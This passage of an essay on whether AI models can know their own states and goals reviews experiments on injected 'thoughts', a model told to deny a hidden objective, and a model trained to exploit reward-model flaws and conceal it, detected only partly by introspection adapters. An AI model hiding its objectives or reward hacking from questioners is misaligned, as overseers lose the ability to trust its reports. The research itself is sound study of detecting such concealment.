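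These results don't contradict those of Plunkett and colleagues, because the questions were different. A network has to use its weights for ceiling height and floor space every time it chooses an apartment. But Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a network doesn't represent a rate across many conversations while it produces a single answer. To know such a rate, the model would need a record of what it had done. Giving the models their own records raised the correlation from 0.04 to 0.19, but a separate model with the same records reached 0.28. A log would therefore help the parcel robot understand itself, but it would help other readers understand the robot at least as much.

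### Testing for access to an internal state

A correct report doesn't show that the model based it on its own internal state. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026), at the AI company Anthropic, tested whether models' reports depend on their internal states by changing those states directly. For each of fifty words, he recorded a model's activity in response to a question about that word and subtracted its average activity for other words. He then added the difference to the model's activity while asking whether it detected an "injected thought" and, if so, what the thought was about.

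At the best injection strength and position in the network, Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injection and correctly named the word in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one. The injections also didn't make it say "yes" more often to unrelated questions. Lindsey counted an answer as a success only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the word, because otherwise it could have learned about the injection by reading its own answer. In a follow-up, *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), the researchers told models in advance that half the trials would contain an injection. A model that always said "yes" would have been right only half the time, and it would still have had to name the word.

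Another of Lindsey's experiments concerned intentions, which are closer to goals than the injected words were. He inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", into a model's answer and then asked whether the model had intended it. The model normally said that the word was an accident. But if he also added the internal activity for "bread" to the network at a point before the answer, the model said that it had intended the word. Its report therefore depended on an earlier internal state, and an experimenter could make the report false by forging that state.

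This is almost a choice-blindness experiment on a language model. The model rejected the inserted word, whereas most people accepted the swapped photograph. But the model had an easier task, because "bread" made no sense in its answer, while either face would have been a reasonable choice.

*A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (2026) cites an argument that behavioural evidence may never be enough to show that a system represents one of its own states as a distinct object. Lindsey concedes that he didn't find such a representation directly. An agent could find its goal without this kind of representation if its reports changed reliably when the goal did, but a success rate of 20% under the best conditions is far from reliable.

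### Models with a hidden objective

An agent may know its objective and still deny having one. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, gave a model an objective in its written instructions and told it to keep the objective secret. When they asked whether it had a hidden objective, it always said no. After they fine-tuned it to admit mistakes in its answers to simple factual questions, it nearly always admitted to the secret objective, and it hardly ever claimed to have one when it had none. The objective was in the model's instructions all along, so the model had denied it because it was told to conceal it, not because it lacked access to it.

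It is harder to tell what has gone wrong when the objective comes from training. Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit the flaws of a *reward model*, a program that scores another model's answers during training, and to conceal this. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, studied an openly available replica that exploited these flaws through 52 behaviours. When questioned, the replica acknowledged only 2 of them.

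Shenoy and colleagues then attached an *introspection adapter*, a small set of extra weights, to the replica. They had trained the adapter on hundreds of other models with known behaviours to make each model describe its own. With the adapter, the replica reported 16 of the 52 behaviours, including one that nobody had trained in directly. But it never reported trying to get high scores from the reward model.

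One reason may be that the adapter had learned to report a single behaviour per model, rather than a purpose behind dozens of behaviours. The model may also have had no such purpose. A model with 52 separate habits and a model whose goal is high scores could behave alike in most tests. The behaviour that nobody trained into the model is some evidence of a common cause, but it doesn't establish that high scores were a terminal goal.

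Strictly speaking, the report also comes from a model that the adapter has changed. The adapter is like an instrument that engineers might fit to the parcel robot to let it read its own network, and such an instrument can be wrong. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, found that the introspection adapter missed some implanted behaviours and consistently reported wrong ones instead. Their own adapter, which also needs the data used to fine-tune the model, detected all seven behaviours in their tests and roughly halved the rate of false reports.

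### Whether any of these failures needs a logical limit

Most of these failures have ordinary explanations. The people with the wrong photograph hadn't checked it against their choice, and the diner had too few meals left to experiment. The model with secret instructions concealed them because it was told to. Plunkett and colleagues' models improved with practice, so the errors they stopped making didn't follow from a theorem.

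The theorems about machine knowledge also concern a different situation. Alexander's proof applies to a machine that never makes a mistake and knows this with certainty. The people and models in these experiments made many mistakes, and the researchers asked them for correct answers, not proofs. The experiments don't show that a Gödelian limit caused these mistakes, or that no such limit exists.

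The closest thing to a logical problem arose when Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned models on records of their own behaviour. The models learned to predict the recorded behaviour, but the fine-tuning also changed how they behaved, so a model could end up describing how it behaved before the fine-tuning. Blandfort and Pawar call this a *fixed-point problem*, because a correct report has to match how the model behaves after learning to give that report.

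A model's report about its own behaviour can be correct even if making the report changes that behaviour. Suppose a model that reports giving in to pushback at rate p actually gives in at rate 0.5 − 0.25p. At first it reports 0% and gives in 50% of the time. If researchers train it to report 50%, its actual rate falls to 37.5%. If they then train it to report 37.5%, the actual rate becomes about 40.6%, and after another round it is about 39.8%. The reported and actual rates both approach 40%, where the report is correct. As long as small changes in the report cause only small changes in behaviour, at least one reported rate will match the actual rate, although repeated training may not find it.

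No report the model could make would be true if it always gives in when it reports a rate below 50% and never gives in when it reports 50% or more. Such a model would resemble the contrary robot, which reads the prediction of its next move and does the opposite. None of these experiments found a model that behaved like this.
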